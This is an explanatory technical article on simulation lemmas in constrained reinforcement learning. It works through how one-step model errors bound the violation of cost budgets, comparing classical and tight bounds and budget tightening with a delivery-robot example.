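# Simulation-lemma bounds: from errors in a learned model to violated constraints

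## Constraints, learned models and the error that has to be bounded

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act over many steps so that it collects as much reward as possible. Safe reinforcement learning also limits the harm the agent may do. Trial and error in the real world can break equipment and injure people, so researchers often let the agent practise in a model of its environment, but no model is exact. Simulation lemmas are theorems that convert a model's error over a single step into a bound on its error over a whole run. When safety matters, that bound determines whether good behaviour in the model is evidence of good behaviour outside it.

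### Rewards, costs and a budget

The standard description of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. For a robot that delivers parcels in an office building, the state might be its position, speed and battery charge, the actions are commands to its wheels, and the robot earns a reward for each parcel it delivers. A policy π is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state.

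A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. The expected return of a policy is the sum of these discounted rewards, averaged over all random outcomes. We use γ = 0.99 here and in every later calculation. A reward then loses half its weight after 69 steps, and the weights of all steps, 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, add up to 1/(1−γ) = 100. This sum is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that count. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, recall that the discount can also be read as a probability 1−γ that the run ends at each step. The robot's run would then have a 1% chance of ending at each step and would last 100 steps on average.

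Nothing so far keeps the robot from knocking people over on its way to a delivery. A designer could subtract a penalty from the reward for each collision. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that nobody can work out the right penalty from a safety requirement before training starts. Too small a penalty produces an unsafe agent, and under too severe a one the agent may fail to learn anything. They would rather keep the task and the safety requirement apart, and they describe the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) as the de facto standard for doing so. A CMDP is an MDP with a second signal, the cost, and a budget d that a human chooses. The expected cost of a policy has the same form as its expected return:

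C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those with C(π) ≤ d.

The robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step in which it touches a person, a wall or furniture, and 0 otherwise. Its total discounted cost can't exceed 100, even if it is always in contact with something. *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E^4)* (Bossens and Bishop, 2021) gives the general form of this ceiling as the largest per-step cost divided by 1−γ. A budget of d = 10 allows the robot to spend a tenth of its discounted time in contact. Eleven steps of contact at the start of a run exceed that budget, while the same eleven steps starting at step 300 add only about 0.5 to the total.

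The budget limits only the average cost, so individual runs can far exceed it. A robot that touches nothing on nine runs out of ten and spends the whole of the tenth pressed against a wall has an expected cost of 10 and satisfies the constraint. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), which deals with industrial plants, accordingly describes CMDPs as offering "only statistical safety guarantees". *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this weakness by adding a check on each action as the agent executes it. Ray and colleagues mention stricter constraints, which limit the probability of a high total cost or the average cost of the worst runs. Simulation lemmas in their usual form concern only the expectation, so even a perfect guarantee from one does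 not rule out a run like the robot's tenth.

### Practising in a model

The agent isn't given the transition probabilities of an office building. If there are few states and actions, it can estimate them by counting. *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the estimate as the number of times an action in some state led to a particular next state, divided by the number of times the agent tried that action in that state. Counting doesn't work for continuous positions and speeds, so a neural network learns from recorded steps to predict the next state, either as a single point or as a probability distribution. Engineers can also write a simulator from the laws of physics.

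The agent then trains inside the model, where its mistakes do no harm. A training algorithm runs a policy there, adds up rewards and costs, adjusts the policy and repeats. It can compute the model cost Ĉ(π), the expected cost under the model's transition probabilities, but the constraint applies to the true cost C(π). *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, defines both the return and the cost limit under the true dynamics, which the agent does not know.

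A policy can stay within its budget in the model and exceed it in reality, as in this example adapted from a three-state construction in *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on moving policies from simulators to real robots. At the start of its run, the delivery robot can take a narrow corridor, which is quick, or a wide detour. In the corridor it may get wedged against a door frame on the first step and stay there, at a cost of 1 for every step that follows. Those later steps have a combined weight of 99. In the model, the chance of getting wedged is 10%, so Ĉ(π) = 0.10 × 99 = 9.9. This is just within the budget, and the algorithm chooses the corridor because it earns more reward. If the real chance is 15%, then C(π) = 0.15 × 99 = 14.85, and the robot exceeds its budget by almost half.

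An engineer who watches 100 attempts at a corridor with a true wedging rate of 15% will see ten or fewer wedgings about one time in ten, so even a careful estimate can be off by five percentage points. Simulators also have errors, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) holds that none is perfect and reviews the physical causes. Real robot parts bend, while the simulator treats them as rigid. Friction varies with speed, contacts alternate between sticking and slipping, and a battery's voltage drops under load, so the motors deliver less torque than the policy relies on. The survey distinguishes the dynamics gap, the distance between the simulator's transition probabilities and the real ones, from the performance gap, the difference in one policy's return between the two. A robust policy can have a small performance gap despite a sizeable dynamics gap. A simulation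 lemma gives a general bound on the performance gap in terms of the dynamics gap.

Optimization makes the problem worse. When higher reward comes with higher cost, an algorithm that maximizes return will end up close to the budget limit, where any underestimate of cost becomes a violation. It will also tend to favour policies whose cost the model underestimates. Aljalbout and colleagues warn of policies that score well in simulation by exploiting its inaccuracies, and Bossens and Bishop warn of behaviours that are "safe in simulation but dangerous in the real world". This happened on hardware when As and colleagues trained a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot in simulators whose physical settings they varied at random, a common technique for making policies robust. The policies kept to the budget in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin in reality, over five trials with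 the car and ten with the robot. To be of much use, a bound therefore has to hold for whichever policy the algorithm chooses, not just for policies fixed in advance.

### Measuring the error of one step

The one-step model error is the distance between the real distribution of the next state and the modelled one, for a single state and action. Three distances are commonly used.

The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. At the mouth of the corridor there are two outcomes, wedged (15% in reality, 10% in the model) and free (85% and 90%), so the L1 distance is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. Its largest possible value is 2. Total variation distance (TV) is half the L1 distance, here 0.05, and never exceeds 1. Gibbs and Su (2002) explain in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* that TV is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two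 distributions give to any single event. Lobel and Parr describe TV in terms of overlap. The two distributions at the corridor share 0.10 + 0.85 = 0.95 of their probability, and TV is the remaining 0.05. Gibbs and Su caution that some authors use the name total variation for twice this quantity. Mixing up the two conventions makes a bound wrong by a factor of two, which can determine whether the bound is usable with a budget of 10.

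L1 and TV do not depend on how far apart the outcomes are. If a model assigns probability 1 to the robot stopping in one place and the robot always stops in another, the TV error is 1, whether the places are a centimetre or a kilometre apart. The Wasserstein distance does depend on how far apart they are, because it is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If the wedged position is half a metre from the free one, 0.05 of the probability must move half a metre, and the Wasserstein distance is 0.025 metres.

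| Next state in reality, and in the model | L1 | TV | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedged with probability 0.15, and 0.10 (half a metre from free) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.025 m |
| Certain to stop at 1.00 m, and at 1.01 m | 2 | 1 | 0.01 m |
| 1% chance of being 100 m away, and no such chance | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 m |

The disagreement in the bottom row can be arbitrarily large. In an example that Gibbs and Su take from a textbook by Dudley, a probability of 1/n is placed at a distance of n. As n grows, TV shrinks towards zero, while the Wasserstein distance stays at 1.

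The choice matters because models do not all learn in the same way. In *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang (2024) observes that the theory usually asks for a small TV error, whereas many practical models predict a single next state and learn by reducing its squared distance to the actual one. Such a model can be within a centimetre every time and still have a TV error of 1. These small errors matter little if future cost varies smoothly with the robot's position, and in that case Jiang considers the Wasserstein distance the appropriate measure. Future cost does not vary smoothly at a door frame, where a centimetre can be the difference between a robot that rolls on freely and one that goes on to accumulate a cost of 99.

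### Occupancy, slack and useless bounds

A model has a one-step error for each state-action pair, and a bound has to combine these errors into one number. The lecture notes *Approximate Planning* use the largest error. This covers every policy at once, but Luo and colleagues point out that such a maximum is hard to achieve, or even assess, in practice. A large error in one storeroom would set the number for the whole building, even if the robot never goes in. An average avoids this if it gives more weight to the states and actions the policy uses more.

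Those weights are the policy's occupancy, the discounted share of time it spends in each state and action:

(1−γ) × [P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …]

The factor 1−γ makes the shares add up to 1. *Approximate Planning* leaves it out, so its shares add up to the effective horizon. For the corridor policy, the shares in the model are 0.01 for the starting point, 0.099 for the wedged position and 0.891 for everything else. Expected cost is the average per-step cost under these shares times the effective horizon, which again gives 0.099 × 100 = 9.9. In reality, the share of the wedged position is 0.1485. Occupancy thus depends on the transition probabilities as well as the policy, so model error averaged over the places the robot visits in the model may differ from model error averaged over the places it visits in the building.

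Whatever error figure is used, a bound of this kind gives a slack Δ, a proven upper limit on the difference between C(π) and Ĉ(π). The policy's real cost is then at most Ĉ(π) + Δ, so it is guaranteed to stay within the budget d only if Ĉ(π) ≤ d − Δ. In the corridor the true difference is 4.95. A bound with exactly that slack would require a model cost of at most 5.05, which would correctly rule out a policy that always takes the corridor.

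Real bounds are rarely so exact, and researchers call a bound vacuous when it is too loose to be informative. Lobel and Parr describe earlier simulation lemmas as vacuous at large discount factors. A bound is literally vacuous once Δ reaches the largest possible cost. C(π) and Ĉ(π) both lie between 0 and 100, so we already know they differ by no more than 100 without the bound.

For a constraint, the bound becomes useless far earlier, once the slack Δ reaches the budget d. If both are 10, only a policy with a model cost of exactly zero passes the test, and for the delivery robot that may mean never leaving its charging dock. With any larger slack, no policy passes. If rewards also lie between 0 and 1 and the same limit applies to returns, a slack of 40 still gives a useful guarantee, because a policy that earns 90 in the model will earn at least 50 in reality. With the same slack on costs,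 a policy with no collisions in the model might still cost 40, four times the budget. Its real cost may well be under 10, but the bound cannot guarantee that. A designer who wants d = 1 needs a slack below 1, even though total cost can reach 100.

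## The classical simulation lemma and its exact worst case

The classical simulation lemma gives a slack calculated from the largest error in the model's per-step cost and the largest error in its transition probabilities. The lemma holds for every policy and starting state.

### A lemma about exploration

The lemma comes from work on exploration, not safety. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) wanted an agent that learns to act almost optimally in an unknown MDP within a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Earlier guarantees for general MDPs were asymptotic and did not bound the number of steps needed.

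Their algorithm, Explicit Explore or Exploit (E3), counts the outcomes of each action in each state. Once the agent has tried every action in a state often enough, the algorithm marks the state as known. It then plans in a partial model made up of the known states and one absorbing state (a state the agent can't leave) that represents all the others. Kearns and Singh prove that either some policy that stays in the known states is already close to optimal, or some policy has a fair chance of soon reaching an unknown state, where the agent will learn something new. The agent can tell which case it is in only if policies have about the same value in the estimated model as in reality. The simulation lemma guarantees this, and so determines how many tries make a state known.

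The original version requires every transition probability and every expected reward to lie within α of its true value. The return of any policy in the model is then within ε of its true return, provided that α is of the order of (ε/(N·T·G))². Here N is the number of states, T is a horizon somewhat longer than 1/(1−γ), and G is the largest return possible in T steps. The proof sets aside paths through the MDP that include a transition with probability below some threshold β. Such paths are rare, so they contribute little to the return. On all other paths, each transition probability is large compared with α, so the model's relative error in it is small and remains small when compounded over T steps. Setting β = √α balances the errors from the two groups of paths, which is why the condition contains a square.

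For 100 states, γ = 0.99, rewards up to 1 and a tolerance of ε = 10, T is about 230 steps and α is a few trillionths. The number of tries grows with (N·T·G/ε)⁴, which is about 8 × 10²² before any constants. This number is polynomial, as Kearns and Singh needed, but nobody could collect that much data.

Bounds of this kind predate the name "simulation lemma". Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost*, trace them to Fox, who approximated MDPs by ones with finitely many states, and to Whitt, who extended the results to general MDPs by merging similar states. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016), in *Policy Error Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Factored Linear Models*, credit Whitt (1978) with the first bound on the loss from following a policy planned in an inexact model.

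Later authors replaced the condition on single probabilities with one on the whole distribution of the next state, a change that Lobel and Parr trace to a 2003 paper by Kakade, Kearns and Langford. The modern lemma takes ε_T to be the largest L1 distance between the real and the modelled next-state distributions over all states and actions, and ε_R to be the largest error in the per-step reward or cost. If rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1, the slack is

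Δ = ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²)

The formula is still commonly used. For example, *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states it as a standard result and uses it in a longer proof.

### The proof by recursion

Fix a policy. Let V(s) be its expected discounted cost from state s onward in reality, and V̂(s) the same quantity in the model. At the starting state these are C(π) and Ĉ(π). Each satisfies a Bellman equation, which splits the future into the present step and everything after it:

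V(s) = c(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′)

V̂(s) = ĉ(s) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V̂(s′)

The sums run over next states s′, and c, ĉ, P and P̂ are the real and modelled costs and transition probabilities under the policy. Subtracting one equation from the other, and adding and subtracting γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V(s′), gives three differences:

V(s) − V̂(s) = [c(s) − ĉ(s)] + γ Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

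The difference in present cost is at most ε_R.

The middle sum is the harm from one wrong transition when all later transitions follow the real dynamics. Future costs V(s′) lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), which is 100 here. Both distributions add up to 1, so subtracting the same constant from every V(s′) leaves the sum unchanged. Subtracting 50 puts the future costs between −50 and 50, so the sum is at most 50 times the L1 distance. In general, it is at most ε_T/(2(1−γ)). Without the subtraction, the bound would be twice as large.

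The last sum is an average, under the model's probabilities, of the same gap one step later. If D is the largest gap over all states, this average is at most D. Putting the pieces together,

D ≤ ε_R + γε_T/(2(1−γ)) + γD

Moving γD to the left and dividing by 1−γ gives the lemma. For example, if the model's costs are exact and its L1 error is 0.02, the inequality becomes D ≤ 0.99 + 0.99D, so D is at most 99.

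The proof for returns is the same, with rewards in place of costs. In a CMDP, both bounds hold at once. They use the same ε_T, because rewards and costs depend on the same transitions, but each signal has its own ε_R. If the per-step cost is at most c_max instead of 1, the transition term is multiplied by c_max.

The proof does not depend on how the policy was chosen, so even an optimizer that exploits the simulator can't find a policy whose real cost exceeds its model cost by more than Δ. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) warns of such optimizers.

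The lemma also limits how much return an agent loses by planning in the model. Lobel and Parr compare the best policy in reality with the best policy in the model. The model may underestimate the real optimum's return by up to Δ and overestimate its own optimum's return by up to Δ, so the loss is at most 2Δ. This argument requires the model's optimum to score at least as well in the model as the real optimum does. With a budget, that can fail, because the model may overestimate the real optimum's cost and rule it out. A policy that satisfies Ĉ(π) ≤ d still has a real cost of at most d + Δ, so it exceeds the budget by at most Δ.

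### Why the horizon enters twice

An error in the per-step cost adds at most ε_R at each step, and the discount weights sum to 1/(1−γ), so the error in the discounted total is at most ε_R/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, a model that understates the cost of every step by 0.01 understates the total by 1.

A transition error can also occur at every step, which gives one factor of 1/(1−γ). But a wrong transition puts the robot in the wrong place, and the consequences can last for the rest of the run, so each error can contribute up to another factor of 1/(1−γ). The formula has an extra γ because a transition affects costs only from the next step on. With a one-step TV error of 0.01 (an L1 error of 0.02), the two factors of 100 and the extra γ give a slack of 99. Luo and colleagues therefore regard reward errors as mild compared with transition errors.

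The corridor from the previous section shows how pessimistic this bound can be. For the corridor's L1 error of 0.10, the lemma gives a slack of 495, almost five times the largest possible cost, while the true difference is 4.95. The factor of 100 between them is one of the two horizon factors in the bound. The robot faces the misjudged transition only once, on its first step, whereas the lemma allows for an error of that size on every step.

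The gap between reality and model also has an exact formula, which Jamieson, in *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, a set of university lecture slides, calls the simulation lemma. With known costs it is

V − V̂ = γ (I − γP̂)⁻¹ (P − P̂) V

The matrix (I − γP̂)⁻¹ equals I + γP̂ + γ²P̂² + …, so it contains the discounted number of visits to each state in the model. The formula sums, over these visits, the error that one wrong transition causes in the expected future cost. In the corridor, the policy visits the misjudged spot once, the model misplaces 0.05 of the probability there, and being wedged rather than free changes the future cost by 100. The result is 0.99 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.95, which is exactly the true difference. The classical lemma follows from the formula if every visit has the largest error and every error has the largest possible consequence. An agent can't evaluate the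 formula, because P and V belong to the real environment.

### Counting misplaced probability once

The classical slack is too large even if the error is the same at every step. Lobel and Parr traced the excess to the recursion, in which a new share ε_T/2 of the probability goes astray at each step and each share counts for the full remaining cost. With a TV error of 0.01, the shares add up to 1 after 100 steps and to 3 after 300, although the total probability is only 1. The recursion overcounts because a robot that is already in the wrong place can't go astray again and add the full remaining cost a second time.

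Lobel and Parr avoid this by tracking the overlap between the real and modelled state distributions, which is the sum over all states of the smaller of the two probabilities after t steps. The overlap starts at 1 because the two distributions start out the same. If x is the TV error ε_T/2, then from any state the real and modelled next-state distributions share at least 1−x of their probability, so at least that fraction of the overlap survives each step. (The printed proof has a maximum over states here where it needs a minimum, but this does not affect the result.) After t steps the overlap is at least (1−x)^t. With x = 0.01, it is still at least about 37% after 100 steps, while the recursion's lower bound has fallen to zero.

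Within the overlap, real and modelled costs differ by at most ε_R. Outside it the worst that can happen is a cost of 1 in reality and 0 in the model. The difference in expected cost at step t is therefore at most 1 − (1−ε_R)(1−x)^t. Multiplying by γ^t and adding up all steps gives Lobel and Parr's theorem:

Δ = 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_T/2))

This slack never exceeds 1/(1−γ), the largest possible cost, so it is never vacuous in the literal sense.

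The discount can also be read as a chance of 1−γ that the run ends at each step, which makes the formula easier to interpret. If a real robot and its simulated twin move together for as long as the probabilities allow, then at γ = 0.99 and x = 0.01, each step has a 1% chance of ending the run and, if the run continues, a 1% chance of separating the twins. The average run lasts 100 steps, and the twins stay together for an average of 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 50.25 of them. The slack is the remaining 49.75 steps.

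Lobel and Parr show that the classical bound is the best straight-line approximation to theirs near zero error. As the error grows, their bound falls further below the classical one.

### The worst case as a violated constraint

Lobel and Parr's bound is tight, meaning that for any permitted ε_R and ε_T there is a pair of MDPs whose values differ by exactly Δ. Their two-state example concerns rewards, but it describes a safety failure when reversed for costs.

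Suppose the delivery robot circles an open hall. In the model it can do so forever without touching anything, so Ĉ(π) = 0. In reality each step carries a chance x that the robot catches on a shelf and stays there, at a cost of 1 per step from then on. The real cost satisfies its own Bellman equation. From the hall, the next step leads back to the hall with probability 1−x and to the shelf, where the future cost is 100, with probability x:

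C = 0.99 × [(1−x)C + 100x]

For x = 0.01, the solution is C = 49.75, which exactly equals Lobel and Parr's slack, compared with a classical slack of 99.

No test on model cost, however strict, would reject this policy, because its model cost is zero. Yet its true cost is almost five times the budget of 10. A designer who knows only that the model's largest TV error is 0.01 therefore can't certify any policy at this budget.

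| One-step TV error x (γ = 0.99, costs known) | Classical slack | Lobel and Parr's slack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.75 |
| 0.05 | 495 | 83.2 |

The improvement is largest at the bottom of the table, where neither bound is useful for a budget of 10. To keep the slack under 10, x has to be below about 0.0010 by the classical bound and below about 0.0011 by the tight one. When costs are known, the tight slack equals the classical slack divided by (1 + classical slack/100), so a classical slack of 99 falls by half, but one of 10 falls only to 9.1. In general, for a budget of d, the tight bound raises the permissible error by a factor of 1/(1 − d/100), so the gain shrinks as the budget gets stricter. The permissible error doubles for a budget of 50, but rises by only 11% for a budget of 10 and 1% for a budget of 1.

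The improvement can be useful for returns. If a policy earns 90 in the model and x is 0.01, the classical bound guarantees nothing, while Lobel and Parr's bound guarantees a real return of about 40.

The discount factor matters as much as the error. Here x is fixed at 0.001:

| Discount γ | Largest possible cost | Classical slack | Lobel and Parr's slack | Tight slack as share of largest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
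| 0.9 | 10 | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999 | 500 | 50% |

From the first row to the second, the effective horizon grows tenfold and the slack about a hundredfold, consistent with the squared horizon in the classical formula. From the second row to the third, the tight slack grows only 55-fold. In the third row, the effective horizon of 1,000 steps equals the average time before the twins part, and the slack begins to level off towards its ceiling. Even so, a slack of half the largest possible cost is far more than any sensible constraint budget.

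A designer could scale the budget with the horizon, for example by always setting it to a tenth of the largest possible cost. The tight bound then permits an error of about 0.012 at γ = 0.9, 0.0011 at 0.99 and 0.00011 at 0.999, so the model's error must fall about tenfold each time the horizon grows tenfold. If the budget instead stays at 10 while γ rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the permitted error falls about a hundredfold, to 0.00001.

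### Runs of fixed length

Many tasks end after a set number of steps H and use no discount. Lobel and Parr give both bounds for this case. The classical one is

Δ = ε_R·H + ε_T·H(H−1)/4

A wrong transition can now do harm only in the steps that remain, which on average is half the run. This is why the formula contains roughly half of H² where the discounted version has the full square of the effective horizon. The tight version again adds up the probability outside the overlap, step by step:

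Δ = H − (1−ε_R)·(2/ε_T)·(1 − (1−ε_T/2)^H)

For a run of 1,000 steps with known costs and a TV error of 0.001 per step, the classical slack is 499.5 and the tight slack is 368, where the largest possible cost is 1,000. If the robot may be in contact with something for at most 10 of the 1,000 steps, both bounds require a TV error of at most about 0.00002, or one misplaced transition in 50,000. Allowing 100 steps of contact raises the limit to 0.00020 under the classical bound and 0.00021 under the tight one.

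The hall with the shelf shows that the requirement of one in 50,000 isn't an artefact of the proof. At that rate, the robot has a 2% chance of getting caught at some point in the run. When it does, it spends about 500 steps in contact on average, so the expected number of contact steps per run is about 10.

Errors in the cost signal deserve attention here even though their contribution to the bound grows only linearly with the horizon. Over 1,000 steps, a cost error of 0.01 per step adds up to 10, which is enough on its own to use up a budget of 10.

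### The price of an accurate model

Jamieson analyses how much data the learner needs in the most favourable case, where it can put the system in any state, try any action and observe the next state as often as it likes. The number of tries per state and action must grow in proportion to the number of states and to 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²), where ε is the slack the designer will accept. The horizon, 1/(1−γ), appears to the fourth power because the lemma's bound grows with its square, and halving a statistical error takes four times as many observations.

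With the constants from Jamieson's proof, a classical slack of 10 for 100 states and four actions at 95% confidence requires about 39 million tries of each action in each state, or about 15 billion in all. That is far below 8 × 10²², but still far too many for a robot that has to drive to each spot. A slack of 10 also uses up the whole budget, leaving none for the policy.

A learner that only needs a high return requires less data. Jamieson shows that the total then grows with the number of states instead of its square, and with the third power of the horizon. Less data is enough because the model is checked only against the optimal value function, which is fixed before any data arrive. A constraint, however, concerns the cost of the policy the algorithm picks, and that policy depends on the same data as the model's errors. Jamieson warns that the standard statistical inequality does not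 apply to such a quantity, so the argument does not extend directly to constraints. One benefit of the extra data is an L1 guarantee for every state and action, which avoids this problem.

Ávila Pires and Szepesvári expect the largest error to shrink slowly, even with more data, when the data are spread unevenly. Since Lobel and Parr's bound is tight, a smaller slack requires additional information about the task.

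Some of that information is already in the model. Bozkurt and colleagues prove a bound that uses the model's own future costs V̂ instead of their theoretical maximum. When the per-step costs are known, it implies a slack of at most γx/(1−γ) times the range of V̂, the difference between its highest and lowest values over all states. This doesn't help in the hall example, because the range is the full 100. But suppose that in the model staff soon free a stuck robot, so that no state has an expected future cost above 20. The slack at x = 0.01 then falls from 99 to 19.8, and the permissible error at a budget of 10 rises from 0.001 to 0.005. The designer must still be sure that the error is at most x at the shelf too, because if nobody frees the robot in reality, the model is wrong about that state by much more.

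The same paper also covers unbounded costs, such as the squared distance from a set course. With these costs, the largest gap over all states can be infinite, in which case a bound on it is uninformative. The paper therefore divides the gap at each state by a weight that grows with the expected cost, which gives a finite bound for any particular starting state. Other methods average the error over the states a policy visits, or assume that similar states have similar futures.

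## Lowering the budget to allow for model error: the E4 algorithm

A policy that just meets the budget d in the model may exceed it in reality by up to the slack Δ. A designer can prevent this by planning with the smaller budget d − Δ, a method known as budget tightening. The E4 algorithm of Bossens and Bishop uses this method to keep an agent within budget even while it is still collecting data for its model.

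### A hazard missing from the model

Suppose the delivery robot can work on either of two routes. In the loading bay it earns a reward of 0.9 per step but brushes against crates on 12% of its steps. In the back hallway it earns 0.5 per step and touches something on 2% of its steps. Over a discounted run, the loading bay gives a return of 90 and a cost of 12, and the hallway gives a return of 50 and a cost of 2.

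Always choosing the loading bay would exceed the budget of 10, so the best policy in the model picks a route at random before each run, choosing the loading bay 80% of the time. Its return is 82 and its model cost is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10, which uses the whole budget. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) point out in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* that a CMDP may have no optimal policy without randomness, whereas an ordinary MDP always has one.

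Now suppose the model is exact except for one thing. On each step in the real loading bay, there is a chance of 1 in 5,000 that the robot snags on a loose packing strap and stays there, earning nothing and incurring a cost of 1 per step. The real cost of the loading bay then satisfies

C = 0.12 + 0.99 × [0.9998 C + 0.0002 × 100]

so C = 13.7 instead of 12. The optimized policy has a real cost of 0.8 × 13.7 + 0.2 × 2 = 11.4. The model's total variation (TV) error is 0.0002, for which Lobel and Parr's formula gives a slack of 1.94. The lemma's guarantee of at most 11.94 holds, but the robot is over budget.

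### Why testing one policy is not enough

The model is exact in the hallway, so an engineer who compares it with recorded runs there will find perfect agreement. The optimizer then sends the robot to the loading bay on four runs out of five. Even a tight bound, if it holds only for the hallway policy, doesn't limit the error for the policy that the robot ends up using.

Testing in the loading bay helps, but it takes a lot of data. The chance of recording 5,000 steps without a single snag is 37%, and for 15,000 steps it is still 5%. If the building has 20 loading bays, all with the same hazard, and the engineer records 15,000 steps in each, the chance that at least one shows no snags is 64%. That bay will look the safest in the model, so the optimizer will favor it. To bring that chance down to 5%, the engineer needs about 30,000 steps in each bay.

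Covering 20 options instead of one only doubles the data needed, because the amount grows with the logarithm of the number of options. But with 100 states and five actions, there are 5^100 deterministic policies, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹. The logarithm of this number is proportional to the number of states, so a guarantee for every policy can need many times more data than a guarantee for one. The simulation lemma avoids counting policies by bounding the model error for every state and action, and the data must support all of these bounds at once.

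### What a smaller budget costs

In the two-route example, a slack of 1.94 lowers the planning budget from 10 to 8.06. The best policy in the model now chooses the loading bay 61% of the time, and its real cost is 9.1. Its real return is 73.2, compared with 76.1 for the best policy that meets the real constraint, so tightening the budget lowers the return by about 3 units.

A short argument limits this loss in general. Let π* be the best policy that meets the real constraint, and suppose that some cautious policy π₀ has a real cost of at most d − ξ. Consider a mixture that follows π₀ on a fraction w of runs and π* on the rest. Its real cost is at most d − wξ. The model may overestimate this cost by up to Δ, so the mixture is certain to fit the tightened budget only if

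d − wξ + Δ ≤ d − Δ

The smallest fraction that achieves this is w = 2Δ/ξ. One Δ comes from the tightening and the other from the model's possible overestimate. Since w can't exceed 1, the argument works only if ξ ≥ 2Δ.

At worst π₀ earns nothing, in which case the mixture loses a share w of the return of π*. The policy that the optimizer finds scores at least as well as the mixture in the model. Going from real returns to model returns and back adds the slack for rewards, Δ_R, twice. With a largest possible return of 100, the total loss is at most

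(2Δ/ξ) × 100 + 2Δ_R

In the example, the hallway policy costs 2, so ξ = 8. The formula allows a loss of up to 52, far more than the actual loss of 3, mainly because it assumes that the cautious policy earns nothing, while the hallway policy earns 50.

The next table repeats the example for larger hazards. In each row the designer knows the size of the largest model error but not where it is.

| Real hazard per step | Slack Δ | Tightened budget | Real cost without tightening | Real cost with tightening | Return lost by tightening |
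|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 11.4 | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 13.3 | 6.6 | 8.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 16.3 | no policy left | everything |

In the middle row, 2Δ is 9.4, which is more than ξ, so the general argument doesn't apply, but tightening still finds a policy. In the bottom row, even the hallway's model cost of 2 is over the tightened budget, so the algorithm returns nothing, although there is a policy with a real cost of exactly 10 and a real return of 64.

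The largest ξ that any policy can achieve is called the Slater constant. For a budget of 10, it is at most 10, and it equals 10 only if some policy never incurs a cost. Vaswani and colleagues show that dividing by this constant is not just an artefact of the proof, because a small error ε′ in the estimated cost can make the best policy look infeasible, and the resulting loss of return can be as large as ε′ × 100/ξ. Even with ξ = 10, an error of 0.1 in the estimated cost can reduce the return by 1.

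*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single margin for all policies with a set of transition probabilities that might be the real ones, and the policy must meet its constraint under every one of them. If the set contains all models within the known error, this is never stricter than tightening, since every policy with Ĉ(π) ≤ d − Δ passes. It can be more lenient if the designer knows where the model is reliable. If the set allowed for errors only in the loading bay, the robot could go there on 68% of runs instead of 61%, and its real cost would be exactly 10. The optimization is harder because the worst model changes with the policy and can differ between reward and constraint. Adding penalties to the predicted cost where the model is uncertain has a similar purpose.

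### An average cost limits single runs only weakly

Even when tightening the budget works, it limits only the average cost over runs. By Markov's inequality, if costs are never negative, the probability that a run costs k or more is at most the expected cost divided by k. If the expected cost equals a budget of 10, at most half of all runs can cost 20 or more, and at most a tenth can cost 100 or more. For k = 10 the limit is 100%, so as far as the inequality shows, every run could use the full budget.

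Suppose a designer wants at most 5% of runs to have a cost of 10 or more. Markov's inequality guarantees this if the expected cost is at most 0.5. The slack must then be below 0.5, so the TV error can be at most about 0.00005, or one misplaced transition in 20,000. For a budget of 10, the limit was about one in 900.

Bossens and Bishop suggest using the standard deviation of a run's cost instead. The designer lowers the budget by three standard deviations and plans with what remains. If run costs follow a bell curve, about 0.1% of runs exceed the original budget. If nothing is known about their distribution, the Chebyshev–Cantelli inequality guarantees that fewer than 10% do.

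This is of little use when accidents are rare but severe. For the robot that spends every tenth run pressed against a wall, the standard deviation is 30, so three standard deviations are nine times the budget. When the standard deviation is unknown, Bossens and Bishop estimate it from the largest variance of the per-step cost. For this robot, that variance must include the differences between runs, because contact with the wall always costs exactly 1 and the cost of any given position does not vary.

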